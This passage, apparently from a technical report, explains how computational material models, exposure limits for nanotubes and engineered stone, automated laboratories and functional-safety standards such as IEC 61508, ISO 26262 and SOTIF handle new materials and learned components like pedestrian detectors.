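Assessors score eight criteria, including the range of conditions covered, the treatment of uncertainty and the risk if the model is wrong. The lowest score sets the level, so a model that scores 5 on seven criteria and 2 on the other is at level 2. The level applies to a particular use, so the same software could reach level 4 for one alloy and level 2 for another.

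A model needs both verification and validation to reach the higher levels. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, while validation compares the results with experiments. The validation data must be new to the model, as with the test set for a learned component. In the Hall–Petch example, the equation fits the 9- and 25-micrometre coupons perfectly because those coupons determined σ₀ and k. Only new coupons, such as some with 16-micrometre grains, could test its predictions.

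This rule matters because a model can match a measurement for the wrong reason. Different teams have assumed very different values for the share of laser energy absorbed by the same metal at the same settings. They adjust the value to make up for heat losses that their models leave out. A model tuned this way can match the measured size of the molten pool but still predict the wrong cooling rate, and therefore the wrong grain structure.

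Glaessgen and colleagues put most current tools at level 2, or at most 3, which rules out their use in qualification and certification for now. They know of no complete chain of models, from printing to performance, that is reliable enough for that purpose. But they consider some parts of the chain ready for regular use, namely software that predicts the stresses locked into a part as it cools, or the crystal phases that an alloy forms at a given temperature.

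Static strength is also fairly predictable. A US Navy research programme that ended in 2020 predicted static properties to within 5% of measured values. That accuracy is useful for development but coarse for setting an allowable. In the titanium example, 5% of the A-basis value of 839 MPa is 42 MPa, more than a designer would gain by testing 100 coupons instead of 10. Fatigue is much harder to predict. NASA worked from 2018 to 2025 to link the fatigue life of two printed alloys to their flaws and printing conditions, but the project ended before it reached that goal.

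### Rare flaws and missing data

A fatigue crack often starts at a flaw, so a part's life can depend on its worst flaw. Anyi (2026) notes in *Physics-informed Hierarchical Learning for Defect Characterization and Fatigue Life Prediction* that fatigue data are scarce and expensive, and that a single organisation often does not have enough.

If a dangerous kind of flaw occurred in one specimen in 1,000, a set of 30 coupons would have only a 3% chance of including one. Even a set of 6,299 specimens would include about six, and developers who kept a fifth of the set for testing the model would have about one flawed specimen to test it on. A model could miss this flaw every time and still have a very low average error.

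Simulation can generate rare cases, but estimating their probability can require a lot of computing. Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 random runs, and a single detailed simulation of the molten pool can take days on a large computer. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating mostly the cases likely to fail, then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation. Glaessgen and colleagues think the method needs more research before it is suitable for printed metal.

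Even a large dataset can cause problems if it is biased. If every training specimen came from one printer, using the model on another is a distribution shift, and machine-learning models can be very inaccurate outside the range of their training data. Software can warn users when an input falls outside that range, and the strategy group requires this from level 3. Developers can also train many variants of a model and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This helps, but variants trained on the same biased data may all give the same wrong answer, so confirmation tests on the new printer are better evidence.

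Defenders of models are right that material tests have limits. A test coupon cools differently from the part it is meant to represent, so Kramer and colleagues even say that a coupon represents only itself. If engineers could use a model to find where the two differ, certification could become safer as well as cheaper.

For now, the best use of models is screening. If a model wrongly flags a sound region of a part, the factory wastes a few test coupons, but if it wrongly clears a weak region and nobody tests there, the weak part can enter service. Engineers who use models to reduce testing therefore still need to test some regions where the model predicts no problem.

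### From a predicted compound to a qualified material

AI can also propose materials that nobody has made. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of about 380,000 crystals that its GNoME system predicted to be stable, meaning that, by calculation, they would not lower their energy by breaking up into other known compounds at absolute zero. The list helps chemists choose which materials to try to make, and automated laboratories can attempt some of them. But predicted stability does not show that a factory could cast, weld or print a material by the tonne, or that a part made from it would survive ten years of vibration and salt air.

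Glaessgen and colleagues describe a scale of material maturity that runs from a theoretical concept, through testing, documentation and production in larger sizes and quantities, to a material that designers trust. A predicted compound is at the beginning of that scale. Computer-aided design has helped some alloys move along it, including a printable steel for US Army helicopter gears, but the steel's developers worked with a familiar family of metals and real test data.

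Even among existing alloys, only a small fraction suits printing, because metallurgists developed most of them for casting, forging or welding. When manufacturers print 17-4 stainless steel, the type Senvol used, from powder made with nitrogen gas, the trapped nitrogen stabilises a crystal phase that heat treatment should remove, so much of that phase remains afterwards.

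## How are people protected from the hazards of new substances?

A material that is sound in a finished part can be dangerous as dust. Coupon tests show whether a bracket will hold, but not whether grinding it will harm a worker's lungs. Toxicologists, who study how substances cause harm, and occupational hygienists, who measure and control exposure at work, assess that danger separately. Most of their evidence comes from animal studies and air samples.

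### From a harmful dose to an exposure limit

Toxicologists study what harm a substance can do and at what dose. For a dust, they might start with tests on cells, then have groups of rats breathe several concentrations for 13 weeks and examine their lungs. Hygienists measure how much of the substance reaches workers. They clip a filter and a small pump to a worker's clothing, and a laboratory analyses what the filter collects during the shift.

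An exposure limit connects the two kinds of evidence. In a simplified example with invented figures, rats breathe a dust for six hours a day over 13 weeks and show no harm at 300 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The same daily exposure spread over an eight-hour shift is 225 micrograms per cubic metre. A toxicologist might divide this by 2.5 in case people are more sensitive than rats, by 5 because some workers are more sensitive than others, and by 2 because a working life is much longer than 13 weeks. The limit would then be 225 ÷ 25, or 9 micrograms per cubic metre. These divisors are largely conventions, and using 10 instead of 5 for sensitive workers would halve the limit without any new evidence.

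Most exposure limits apply to the average concentration over eight hours. A worker who spends two hours in air with 3 micrograms per cubic metre and six hours in air with 0.2 has an average exposure of (2 × 3 + 6 × 0.2) ÷ 8, or 0.9 micrograms per cubic metre.

### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder, or several such cylinders nested inside one another. Manufacturers add nanotubes to plastics and battery electrodes to make them stronger or more conductive. The nanotubes' needle-like shape resembles that of asbestos fibres, which cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs.

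*Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity* (Poland, Duffin and colleagues, 2008) compared the effects of carbon nanotubes and asbestos. The researchers injected two long and two short samples of nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, and long or short asbestos into those of other mice, according to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*. The abdomen has the same kind of lining as the lungs. In mice given long fibres of either material, fluid washed from the abdomen contained immune cells and proteins that indicated strong inflammation, and scar-like clumps of cells had formed on the lining. Short asbestos and short or tangled nanotubes did not have these effects, according to Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes*.

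Long, stiff fibres are probably toxic because immune cells, which normally engulf and destroy foreign particles, can't engulf a stiff fibre longer than about 20 micrometres, and the failed attempt causes lasting inflammation. Soft Machines' *Asbestos-like toxicity of some carbon nanotubes*, a blog post on the experiment, therefore attributes the toxicity of such fibres to their physical form rather than their chemistry.

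The experiment was a pilot study that showed inflammation, not cancer, and the injection bypassed the lungs' defences. A later study partly addressed these limitations by having mice inhale the nanotubes. Chemistry World's *Carbon nanotubes found to accumulate in the same region of the lungs* reports that the nanotubes did reach the outer lining of the lung, although the researchers urged caution in interpreting the result.

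The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommended an exposure limit without waiting for human cases. Its *Current Intelligence Bulletin 65* (2013) used the doses that harmed animals to set the limit at 1 microgram of elemental carbon per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. At that limit, a worker who breathes 10 cubic metres of air in a shift would inhale at most 10 micrograms. NIOSH is a research agency, so it can't make the limit legally binding on employers.

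The limit depended on what could be measured as well as on toxicology. NIOSH's 2010 draft had proposed 7 micrograms, the upper estimate of the lowest amount that its measuring method could reliably quantify. NIOSH acknowledged at the time that a working lifetime at that level could still cause early lung damage, and it later lowered the limit partly because sampling had improved, as the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2013) reported. The limit is also set as a mass of carbon, while the mouse experiments suggest that the fibres' length and stiffness matter more, so two workshops with the same reading could pose quite different risks.

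Classification has since become more specific. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one long, stiff type of carbon nanotube, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and judged the evidence on other nanotubes too weak to classify them. In a later study, rats that inhaled MWCNT-7 for two years developed lung tumours. In 2022 the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended treating multi-walled tubes at least 30 nanometres wide and 5 micrometres long as presumed human carcinogens.

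### When nobody has tested the material

Most new materials have not been tested in a two-year rat study, but toxicologists can estimate their hazards from data on similar substances, a method called grouping. A similar chemical formula is not enough, because long and short carbon nanotubes can differ in hazard. A new fibre that is long, stiff and slow to dissolve in the lung should be grouped with asbestos until tests show otherwise, whatever it is made of. Grouping works when scientists understand how the harm arises, but it can mislead them badly when the new material causes harm in a different way.

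Control banding lets employers choose precautions without an exposure limit. They sort each task into a band according to how harmful the material might be and how much of it is likely to get into the air. Each band has a standard set of controls, such as general ventilation, extraction at the source or full containment.

The CB Nanotool, developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses two scores of up to 100 points. The severity score includes particle shape, solubility and known toxicity, and the probability score covers dustiness, quantity and time spent on the task. Any unknown factor gets 75% of its maximum points. A material with every factor unknown scores 75 on both scales, which puts it in the containment band, so workers would handle it in something like a sealed glove box. An employer who wants cheaper controls has to find out more about the material first.

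A sealed box is a sensible default because it works just as well when the dust's toxicity is unknown. But the bands are coarse, and the score depends on the accuracy of the employer's answers. Air samples are still needed to show that the box doesn't leak, and someone will eventually have to open it for cleaning.

### Engineered stone

Engineered stone consists of crushed quartz or a similar mineral, bound with resin and pressed into slabs, mostly for kitchen worktops. A finished worktop is harmless, but cutting a hole for the sink releases fine crystalline silica, which scars the lungs. The resulting disease, silicosis, is incurable and keeps getting worse after exposure ends. Doctors have known about it in miners and stonemasons for generations.

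The slabs reached Australia in the late 1990s and came to hold more than half of the worktop market. The first reported Australian case of silicosis linked to them was in 2015, according to the *Decision Regulation Impact Statement* (2023) from Safe Work Australia, the national body for workplace safety policy. Health authorities and regulators began screening stoneworkers in 2018. Of the 4,743 examined, about 520 (11%) had probable or confirmed silicosis. Many were young. In the states and territories covered, workers under 35 made 7 successful compensation claims for silicosis in the seven years to mid-2018 and 100 in the next three years.

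The material is part of the explanation. Engineered stone typically contains 85–95% crystalline silica, compared with 10–45% in granite, according to *Petition 609 to Revise 8 CCR § 5204*, an evaluation by staff of Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency (Noth, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Cutting it commonly releases more particles under 0.1 micrometres wide, which penetrate deeper into the lungs. Resin may also shield the particles' reactive surface until they get there. Such small particles hardly count towards limits based on mass. A thousand particles 0.1 micrometres across weigh as much as one particle 1 micrometre across, but have ten times its surface area.

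Even so, the hazard was already known. Australian law had required employers to control silica dust since 2011, and an exposure limit existed. Safe Work Australia describes an industry of small workshops whose owners and workers, many of them migrants without formal training as stonemasons, often did not know the risk. In their safety data sheets, some suppliers described the slabs as "not classified as hazardous" and then disclosed that cutting them could release respirable silica. Regulators carried out too few inspections. Silicosis also takes years to appear, so a workshop could seem safe long after the dust had begun to harm its workers.

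The government considered banning only slabs with 40% silica or more. Safe Work Australia advised against this threshold because nobody had shown that slabs below it were safe, and it feared that workers would take less care with a product they believed to be safer. It estimated that a complete ban would cost A$251 million over the implementation period and the following ten years, nearly all of it for licensing work on worktops already installed. At A$4.9 million per case of silicosis, the complete ban would pay for itself by preventing 51 cases, and the partial ban by preventing 49. About 520 of the workers screened already had the disease, so the economic case for a complete ban was strong even if the estimates were fairly inaccurate.

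Industry groups argued that stricter control of cutting would be enough. California has since tried something close to that, with discouraging results. Its rules have required wet cutting and high-grade powered respirators since December 2023. Noth and colleagues report that inspectors found violations at 120 of the 127 workshops where they completed inspections, and halted work at 25. Even compliance might not have been enough. In a study of workshops in Georgia, 51% of the 63 workers who used only wet methods were exposed to at least the US legal limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and one reading reached 370. A sealed, ventilated cutting enclosure would protect workers better, but Noth and colleagues knew of none in California's worktop industry.

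Confirmed cases of silicosis among California workers who fabricate engineered stone countertops rose from 52 through 2022 to 531 by March 2026. Doctors were looking harder for the disease by then, so the increase overstates its growth. Of the 531 workers, 29 had died. In May 2026 California's standards board voted unanimously to start the process of banning the work, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Standards Board Advances Efforts to Protect Workers from Silicosis* (2026). Cal/OSHA was still taking comments on an updated draft in October, according to its *Emergency Rulemaking to Prohibit the Fabrication of Engineered Stone Countertops* (2026).

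Australia banned nearly all work with new engineered stone slabs from 1 July 2024 and imports from 1 January 2025, according to *Engineered stone prohibition* by ASSEA, the country's asbestos and silica safety agency. Noth and colleagues call the ban a success, noting that safer products are replacing the old ones and no job losses have been reported. Safe Work Australia's review is more cautious, finding that the ban is operating as intended but is still at an early stage. Case numbers can't yet be used to judge the ban, because workers exposed before 2024 will keep falling ill for years.

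The ban also unintentionally prevented people from reinstalling old worktops, and Safe Work Australia (2025) recommended changing the regulations to allow it. The replacement products also need monitoring, because many use glass or feldspar instead of crystalline silica and toxicologists know little about the dust they give off. Removing a hazard is the preferred control in the usual order, but it protects workers only if the substitute is safer.

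### What European law requires, and what it only encourages

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to supply safety data before they sell a substance. A company must register each substance it makes or imports in quantities of at least 1 tonne a year, and the data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Since January 2020 the law has also had explicit rules for nanoforms. A nanoform is a form of a substance in which at least half the particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

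Registrants must describe each nanoform's particle size, shape, crystal structure, surface area and surface treatment. They can't assume without justification that data on the ordinary powder also apply to the nanoform. They may group similar nanoforms in one registration if they can justify treating them alike. Companies need not register substances below 1 tonne a year, but they must still protect their own workers.

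REACH deals with substances that a company is ready to make or import. The EU's "safe and sustainable by design" framework is meant to influence earlier decisions, while chemists are still choosing what to make. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on revising the European assessment framework* (2026) updates the 2022 version after two rounds of testing by users. Developers first define the product, its life cycle and the most important questions about it. They then alternate between designing and assessing, starting with simplified methods and adding detail as data arrive. The assessment covers safety and environmental effects from production to disposal, and now also social and economic effects.

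For example, the developer of a new coating might compare three candidate powders before testing any of them on animals. If one consists of long, stiff fibres and another works nearly as well without them, switching to the second costs very little at that stage but a great deal once a factory has been built.

The framework is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. The EU published it on 10 March 2026 as Recommendation (EU) 2026/510, according to *The European Commission has published the new recommendation on the SSbD framework* (2026) by IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute. The European Commission encourages companies to use it, share their data and report openly on what they did, and promises a template for doing so.

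### Does testing come too late?

Critics of this system complain that testing lags far behind invention. Nanotubes became widely known in 1991, 17 years before the mouse experiment and 22 years before the NIOSH limit. Varying the length, width and coating of a single material can produce hundreds of forms. In 2009 Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar estimated that testing the nanomaterials already in use in the United States would take 34 to 53 years at the current rate of spending. Computers can now generate candidate materials far faster than anyone can make them, let alone test them on animals.

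Defenders reply that not every form needs its own animal study. Grouping extends existing data to similar materials, containment protects workers in the meantime, and early screening can stop a hazardous candidate before large-scale production. The nanotube case partly supports them, because researchers suspected the danger from the shape of the fibres, tested for it and recommended a limit before anyone had established harm in humans. The reply is weaker for a material that causes harm in a previously unknown way, because there is no suitable group to put it in.

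Toxicologists knew of the hazard long before the first slab arrived in Australia. The failure was in passing on the warning and controlling the dust, so faster testing would not have saved the stonecutters. Funding inspectors would probably have helped them more than funding further toxicology.

### Laboratories that run their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Many of the products are new and have no toxicological data, so containment is the natural starting point for protecting people.

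The synthesis can also be dangerous. Software that scores experiments only by yield may propose mixing incompatible reagents unless the system blocks such combinations. Many reactions release heat, and warming speeds them up, often doubling the rate for every 10 °C. Doubling every dimension of a vessel gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface for losing heat, so a procedure that is safe in a small vial can run out of control in a larger vessel. If the vessel is sealed, the pressure rises too. A chemist at the bench might notice in time, but automated experiments may run overnight with nobody present.

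Robots also bring ordinary problems. *PREVENT* (2025) lists spills, broken glass, contaminated gloves and mobile robots' lithium-ion batteries, which can explode in a fire. The laser scanners that keep a robot from hitting a bench don't detect a small vial on the floor, and a robot may not register that it has dropped one. *Chemist Eye* (2025), from the University of Liverpool, adds that robots might keep working during a fire until someone shuts them down manually.

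Enclosures and interlocks reduce exposure, but *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) points out that people still set up conventional automated equipment, supervise it and frequently intervene. Engineers can also restrict the system to small quantities and to reagents a chemist has approved, and require a person's permission for anything else. Limits on temperature and pressure are most dependable when separate hardware enforces them, so that a mistake by the planning software can't override them. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes safety boundaries and control mechanisms for laboratories run by AI.

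Other proposals give the robots better information. *PREVENT* combines several kinds of sensing so a robot can check whether it is safe to proceed with a task. *Chemist Eye* uses cameras and a vision-language model, a learned component that interprets images and text, to watch for hazards and people without protective equipment. Such a monitor may detect problems that a smoke detector can't, but it may also miss them, so it makes more sense as an addition to the smoke detector than as a replacement.

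Tests of the planning software give some reason for caution. LabSafety Bench, published in January 2026, tested 19 language and vision-language models on laboratory safety, and none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Newer models would probably do better, but recognising a hazard in a question is easier than responding to one when a robot has just spilled something. *Labference* (2026) therefore tests whether a system takes an appropriate next step after seeing what happened in the experiment.

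There seems to be no public register of accidents in automated laboratories, so nobody can yet say whether people are injured more or less often in them than in ordinary ones. A laboratory that wants to run its robots overnight has to rely on its own hazard analysis and on fault tests, such as overheating an empty vessel to see whether the cut-out works.

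## Why do established safety standards not fit learned components?

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, assume that people write software to a specification. Engineers state what the software must do, design it, write the code and test the result against each earlier stage. They usually draw this sequence as a V, with requirements, design and code down the left side and the matching tests up the right.

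A driverless delivery van might use a learned component to find people in its camera images, and brake if someone is in its path. ISO 26262 grades such functions from ASIL A to ASIL D (ASIL is short for automotive safety integrity level). According to *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of testing methods for machine learning in cars, the grade depends on how often people are exposed to the danger, how well a driver could control it and how severe the outcome could be. People step in front of vans every day, the impact can kill, and this van has no driver to take over. The braking function would therefore probably need ASIL D, which demands the most rigorous development methods.

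### Nobody can fully specify a person

A requirement for ordinary safety software can be both short and complete. M. A. Lundteigen's course text on IEC 61508 gives the example of software that must shut down a reactor when the pressure is high. Once engineers have chosen the threshold, every reading is either above it or not. The van's requirement, to brake for any person in its path, is just as short, but it is incomplete without a specification for recognising a pedestrian. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) asks what that specification is, and nobody has a complete answer. It would have to include a wheelchair user and a child in a dinosaur costume, exclude a mannequin on a cart, and express all this in terms of pixels, the only data the camera supplies.

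An incomplete specification contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

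Engineers can specify parts of the problem. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests a rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, which ordinary software could use to reject false detections. But such rules can only exclude objects, not confirm that something is a person, because most things under 9 feet tall are not people. The paper therefore recommends relaxing the demand for a complete specification when a function depends on perception. This is realistic, but it has a serious drawback, because every later step in the V model checks something against the specification.

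Makers of industrial sensors avoid the need to recognise people by specifying the size of object a sensor must detect. A typical safety laser scanner has to detect a dark cylinder 70 millimetres across, which represents a leg, and the machine stops for anything that size. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that engineers can apply this kind of definition to a learned component too. The document is the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety. But this rule would be impractical for a van on a street, because the van would have to stop for every object as wide as a leg.

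### The data become the specification

Since nobody can write out the requirement for detecting people, the training pictures serve as the specification. Developers collect perhaps a million pictures, and annotators draw a box around each person. An annotator who misses a half-hidden cyclist has in effect written a wrong requirement. If 1% of the pictures contain such a mistake, the specification has 10,000 errors.

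The standards also call for engineers to trace each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it. In Lundteigen's example, the shutdown requirement leads to a particular pressure sensor, wired to channel 5 of a particular input card, and to the valve that the software must operate. An assessor can check each link. For the van, the developers could trace "detect wheelchair users" to 4,000 pictures of wheelchair users but no further, because training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, to fit all the pictures at once, and no identifiable group of weights handles wheelchairs.

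Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, call the lack of a specification linking concrete inputs to outputs a "semantic gap". Safety and machine-learning specialists at a 2024 seminar reached a similar view. Requirements describe people and roads, while a neural network, the usual model for images, works on pixels. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that connecting the two is still an open challenge.

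Developers can solve part of this problem by writing a specification for the training data. It might require pictures of 4,000 wheelchair users, a third of them at night, with two annotators for every picture. A reviewer can usefully check all of these requirements, but the check covers only the training data, not the resulting model. TR 5469 warns that even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that the model will behave as intended for each risk.

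### Review and test coverage lose their meaning

Code review works because a reader can compare a line of code with its purpose. The machine with the rotating blade, described in the first section, had to cut the power once its cover rose 5 millimetres, so a careful colleague would notice if the programmer typed 50 instead of 5. But a weight of 0.0317 in the van's detector is neither right nor wrong on its own, and a colleague who read all the weights would learn almost nothing about which people the detector will miss.

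The detector contains ordinary code that multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the results. TR 5469 goes through IEC 61508's software measures one at a time and finds that coding standards and similar measures suit this code but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. So a supplier can follow every coding rule and still have a detector that fails to detect children.

Structural coverage has the same weakness. It measures how much of the code the tests have run, and IEC 61508 lists several grades, from running every statement to showing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. Suppose an ordinary program brakes if an object is closer than the stopping distance and is not moving out of the way. To cover that decision, testers need an object that is too close and not moving out of the way, one that is too close but moving out of the way,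 and one that is beyond the stopping distance. Each test corresponds to a situation that matters on the road.

A neural network typically has no separate branches of code for different kinds of picture. It puts every picture through the same arithmetic, so testing it with a single photograph of an empty car park can run nearly every line. A report of 100% coverage would be true but give almost no evidence of how the network handles pictures of people. Testing every possible input is also impossible, because even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

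Code coverage is useful for ordinary software because the structure of the code roughly matches the structure of the problem, so untested code points to an untested situation. Coverage never proved that ordinary software was correct, and learned components shouldn't have to meet a standard that other software doesn't. But learned components lack this match between code and problem, which TR 5469 identifies as a reason why many established test methods work poorly on them or not at all.

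### Retraining can change anything

Suppose the van keeps failing to detect people with umbrellas, so the developers add umbrella pictures and retrain the model. On a test set of 1,000 people, the old version missed 20 and the new one missed 15 (the figures are invented). The new version may have fixed 15 of the old misses and added 10 new ones. If most of those 10 are children, the van has become more dangerous for them, even though it misses fewer people overall.

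Changes to ordinary software can also have unexpected effects, so IEC 61508 has engineers analyse the impact of each change, recheck the affected modules and, if necessary, revalidate the whole system. This saves work when a module has clear boundaries. But retraining a neural network can change every weight, so the whole model is affected, and images added to address one risk can weaken the protection against another. The safe course is a full revalidation after every retraining, which is possible but expensive, especially for vehicles that receive frequent over-the-air software updates. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) lists renewed validation and fresh evidence among the recurring burdens of each update.

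Developers can keep the model from changing between releases. In its example classification, TR 5469 accepts learning during operation only where the AI has no effect on a safety function.

### Errors that are neither random nor ordinary faults

The detector's errors are by definition systematic failures, not random ones, because worn hardware does not cause them. With the same picture and weights, it normally gives the same answer. But engineers can't treat the errors like an ordinary software fault, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. A trained model usually still makes some errors when its developers consider it finished, and more training only makes them rarer or moves them to other inputs.

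The error rate is a poor substitute for a failure rate because it can change with conditions that engineers may not have identified. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 10,000 people by day and 1 in 100 at night. If a tenth of the people it encounters appear at night, it misses about 1 in 900 overall. If the van moves to a shift where half of them do, it misses about 1 in 200, although the detector has not changed. A relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but engineers know which conditions matter, such as temperature and electrical load, and can test for them. The conditions that matter to the detector might include fog, umbrellas or new styles of coat.

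Failure rates are also far above what the standards allow. If ten people an hour crossed the van's path and it failed to detect 1 in 1,000 of them in time, it would have 0.01 dangerous failures per hour, which is 1,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest level.

Adding a second copy of a component, the usual remedy for unreliable hardware, helps much less when the component is learned. Two independent relays that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million. Two detectors with the same miss rate may overlook the same person in dark clothing, particularly if they learned from the same pictures. If the second detector misses 30% of the people that the first one misses, both miss about 1 person in 3,300. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* proposes using different models and training sets and treating disagreement between the models as a sign of trouble. This catches only the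 errors that the models do not share.

The same problem affects successive pictures from one camera. A person half-hidden by a hedge looks much the same in five pictures in a row, so a system that misses the person in one is likely to miss them in the others. If the system had an independent 1% chance of missing the person in each picture, five misses in a row would happen only once in 10 billion sequences. Locherer and colleagues suggest treating five successive misses as a warning that a claim in the safety case may no longer hold.

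### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. Engineers often describe this less exactly, as a ban on AI above SIL 1.

That is weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" means strongly advised against, and that a developer who uses the technique anyway should justify it. The entry also covers less than its reputation suggests. TR 5469 gives its full title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table of software architecture techniques, but a camera that looks for people does not correct faults. The entry shows that the standard's writers distrusted AI, but it offers no method for assessing the van's detector. TR 5469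 adds that some other functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

The third edition is expected in early 2027, and IEC's 2025 draft of the software part covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. The draft sorts software into three classes. Existing standards are enough to develop and review class I software. Class II needs additional methods, and no known method would reduce the risk of class III sufficiently.

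The drafts of the new edition's parts differ on which classes they cover. IEC's draft general requirements include class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new specification for AI, and leave out class III. The draft software part lists both classes as covered without that condition. The published text may resolve the difference. Part of TS 22440 was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to the page *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* from ISS, the Serbian standards body, so the new edition could appear before all the guidance it relies on is published.

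The draft general requirements also note that developers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs a model of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for the van, and a buyer could easily assume that the rating covers the detector.

### What SOTIF adds

ISO 26262 defines safety in terms of malfunctions, as *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains. When a pedestrian detector misses someone in dark clothing, the camera, chip and code may all be working as designed. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of danger. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system that performs inadequately even though nothing in it is broken. ISO published the standard as a preliminary specification in 2019 and in full in 2022.

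The standard divides driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. For the van, the four groups might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the van stops | A person in dark clothes crosses at night, and tests show that the van brakes too late |
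| **Unknown** | A person crosses carrying a surfboard; nobody has tested this, but the van would stop | A person crosses carrying a large mirror; nobody has thought of this, and the van would not stop |

Developers deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the system, for example by adding a thermal camera, lowering the vehicle's speed at night or removing unlit roads from its operational design domain. They have to find unknown scenarios first, through analysis, simulation, test drives and reports from the road. They look especially for triggering conditions, the features of a scenario that set off the hazardous behaviour, such as dark clothes against a dark road. They continue until the remaining risk meets their acceptance criterion.

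This is an improvement because it requires developers to look for weaknesses in a system that works as designed, and it treats an incomplete specification as normal. But developers still can't use it to determine how many unknown scenarios remain, and Locherer and colleagues accept that even diligent testing will miss some triggering conditions.

Learned components also make it hard to separate known scenarios from unknown ones. An engineer would count "a person with an umbrella at dusk" as one scenario, but images of it can vary endlessly, and a detector's success on 200 of them doesn't guarantee success on the next. Retraining can also make a known safe scenario hazardous again without anyone noticing. The scheme doesn't specify how many dusk images developers need, or what miss rate in the detector would make the whole van safe enough. The standard has an annex on machine learning, but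 Troubitsyna and colleagues still describe SOTIF as "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing it.

### Are the existing standards enough after all?

Some engineers think the gap is smaller than this suggests. The standards have always allowed tailoring, which means a developer can replace or omit a requirement if they justify the choice. Radlak (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, fits datasets, performance measures and other aspects of machine learning into the standard's existing phases and documents. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes through the standard's software requirements one by one, adapting them and adding new ones where it finds gaps. It assumes that machine learning is confined to individual components within a conventional design. ISO 26262 also offers a precedent, as it already exempts code generated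 from design models from some of its requirements, which *Safely Entering the Deep* points out.

Much of this is persuasive. Hazard analysis, version control, independent review and hardware calculations apply to the van almost unchanged, and discarding them because the product uses AI would be a serious mistake. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, takes a similar position, that developers should use alternative techniques to justify AI against the principles of existing standards.

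Tailoring a safety standard to a learned component can produce a sound process without justifying the safety integrity level (SIL) that usually comes with it. A SIL for software rests on the industry's experience with the prescribed methods, and a team that replaces code review with a review of the training pictures can no longer rely on that experience. The replacement may be just as good, but it does not yet have decades of use to support it, and the IET says there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI.

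The other argument is that the learned part doesn't have to perform a safety function. A model might plan a warehouse truck's route while a conventional scanner stops the truck if anything gets too close. Under TR 5469, existing standards are enough where the AI can't affect the safety function, provided the separation is good enough. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second that brakes gently after a half-second delay stops within 2 metres, so it can treat every object at that distance as a person.

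The van can't rely on a simple backup channel that brakes for any object within its stopping distance. At 50 kilometres an hour, with the same delay and hard braking, it needs about 21 metres to stop. If it braked for everything within that distance, it would stop for parked cars, lamp posts and people waiting at the kerb, and drivers behind might run into it. To brake only when it should, it has to distinguish a person about to cross from a post, which requires perception. A simple backup channel can still prevent some collisions, but it can't fully replace the detector, so the detector remains part of the safety function.

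A warehouse robot in TR 5469 is an easier case than the van. A neural network uses the robot's camera images to estimate the distance to objects in view, and ordinary software stops the motor if something is too close. Existing standards cover everything except the network and the distance image it produces. The specification is also much easier than the van's, because a distance has a correct value that can be measured. The report still puts the network in class II. The developers have to decide how many training pictures are enough, whether the warehouse resembles those pictures and when they can stop testing, and established standards contain no method for making these decisions.

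## What do the standards written for machine learning add?

Several newer documents address the decisions that established standards leave open, some for learned components and others for whole automated vehicles.

| Document | Applies to | Kind of document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in any industry | Technical report | Published January 2024 |
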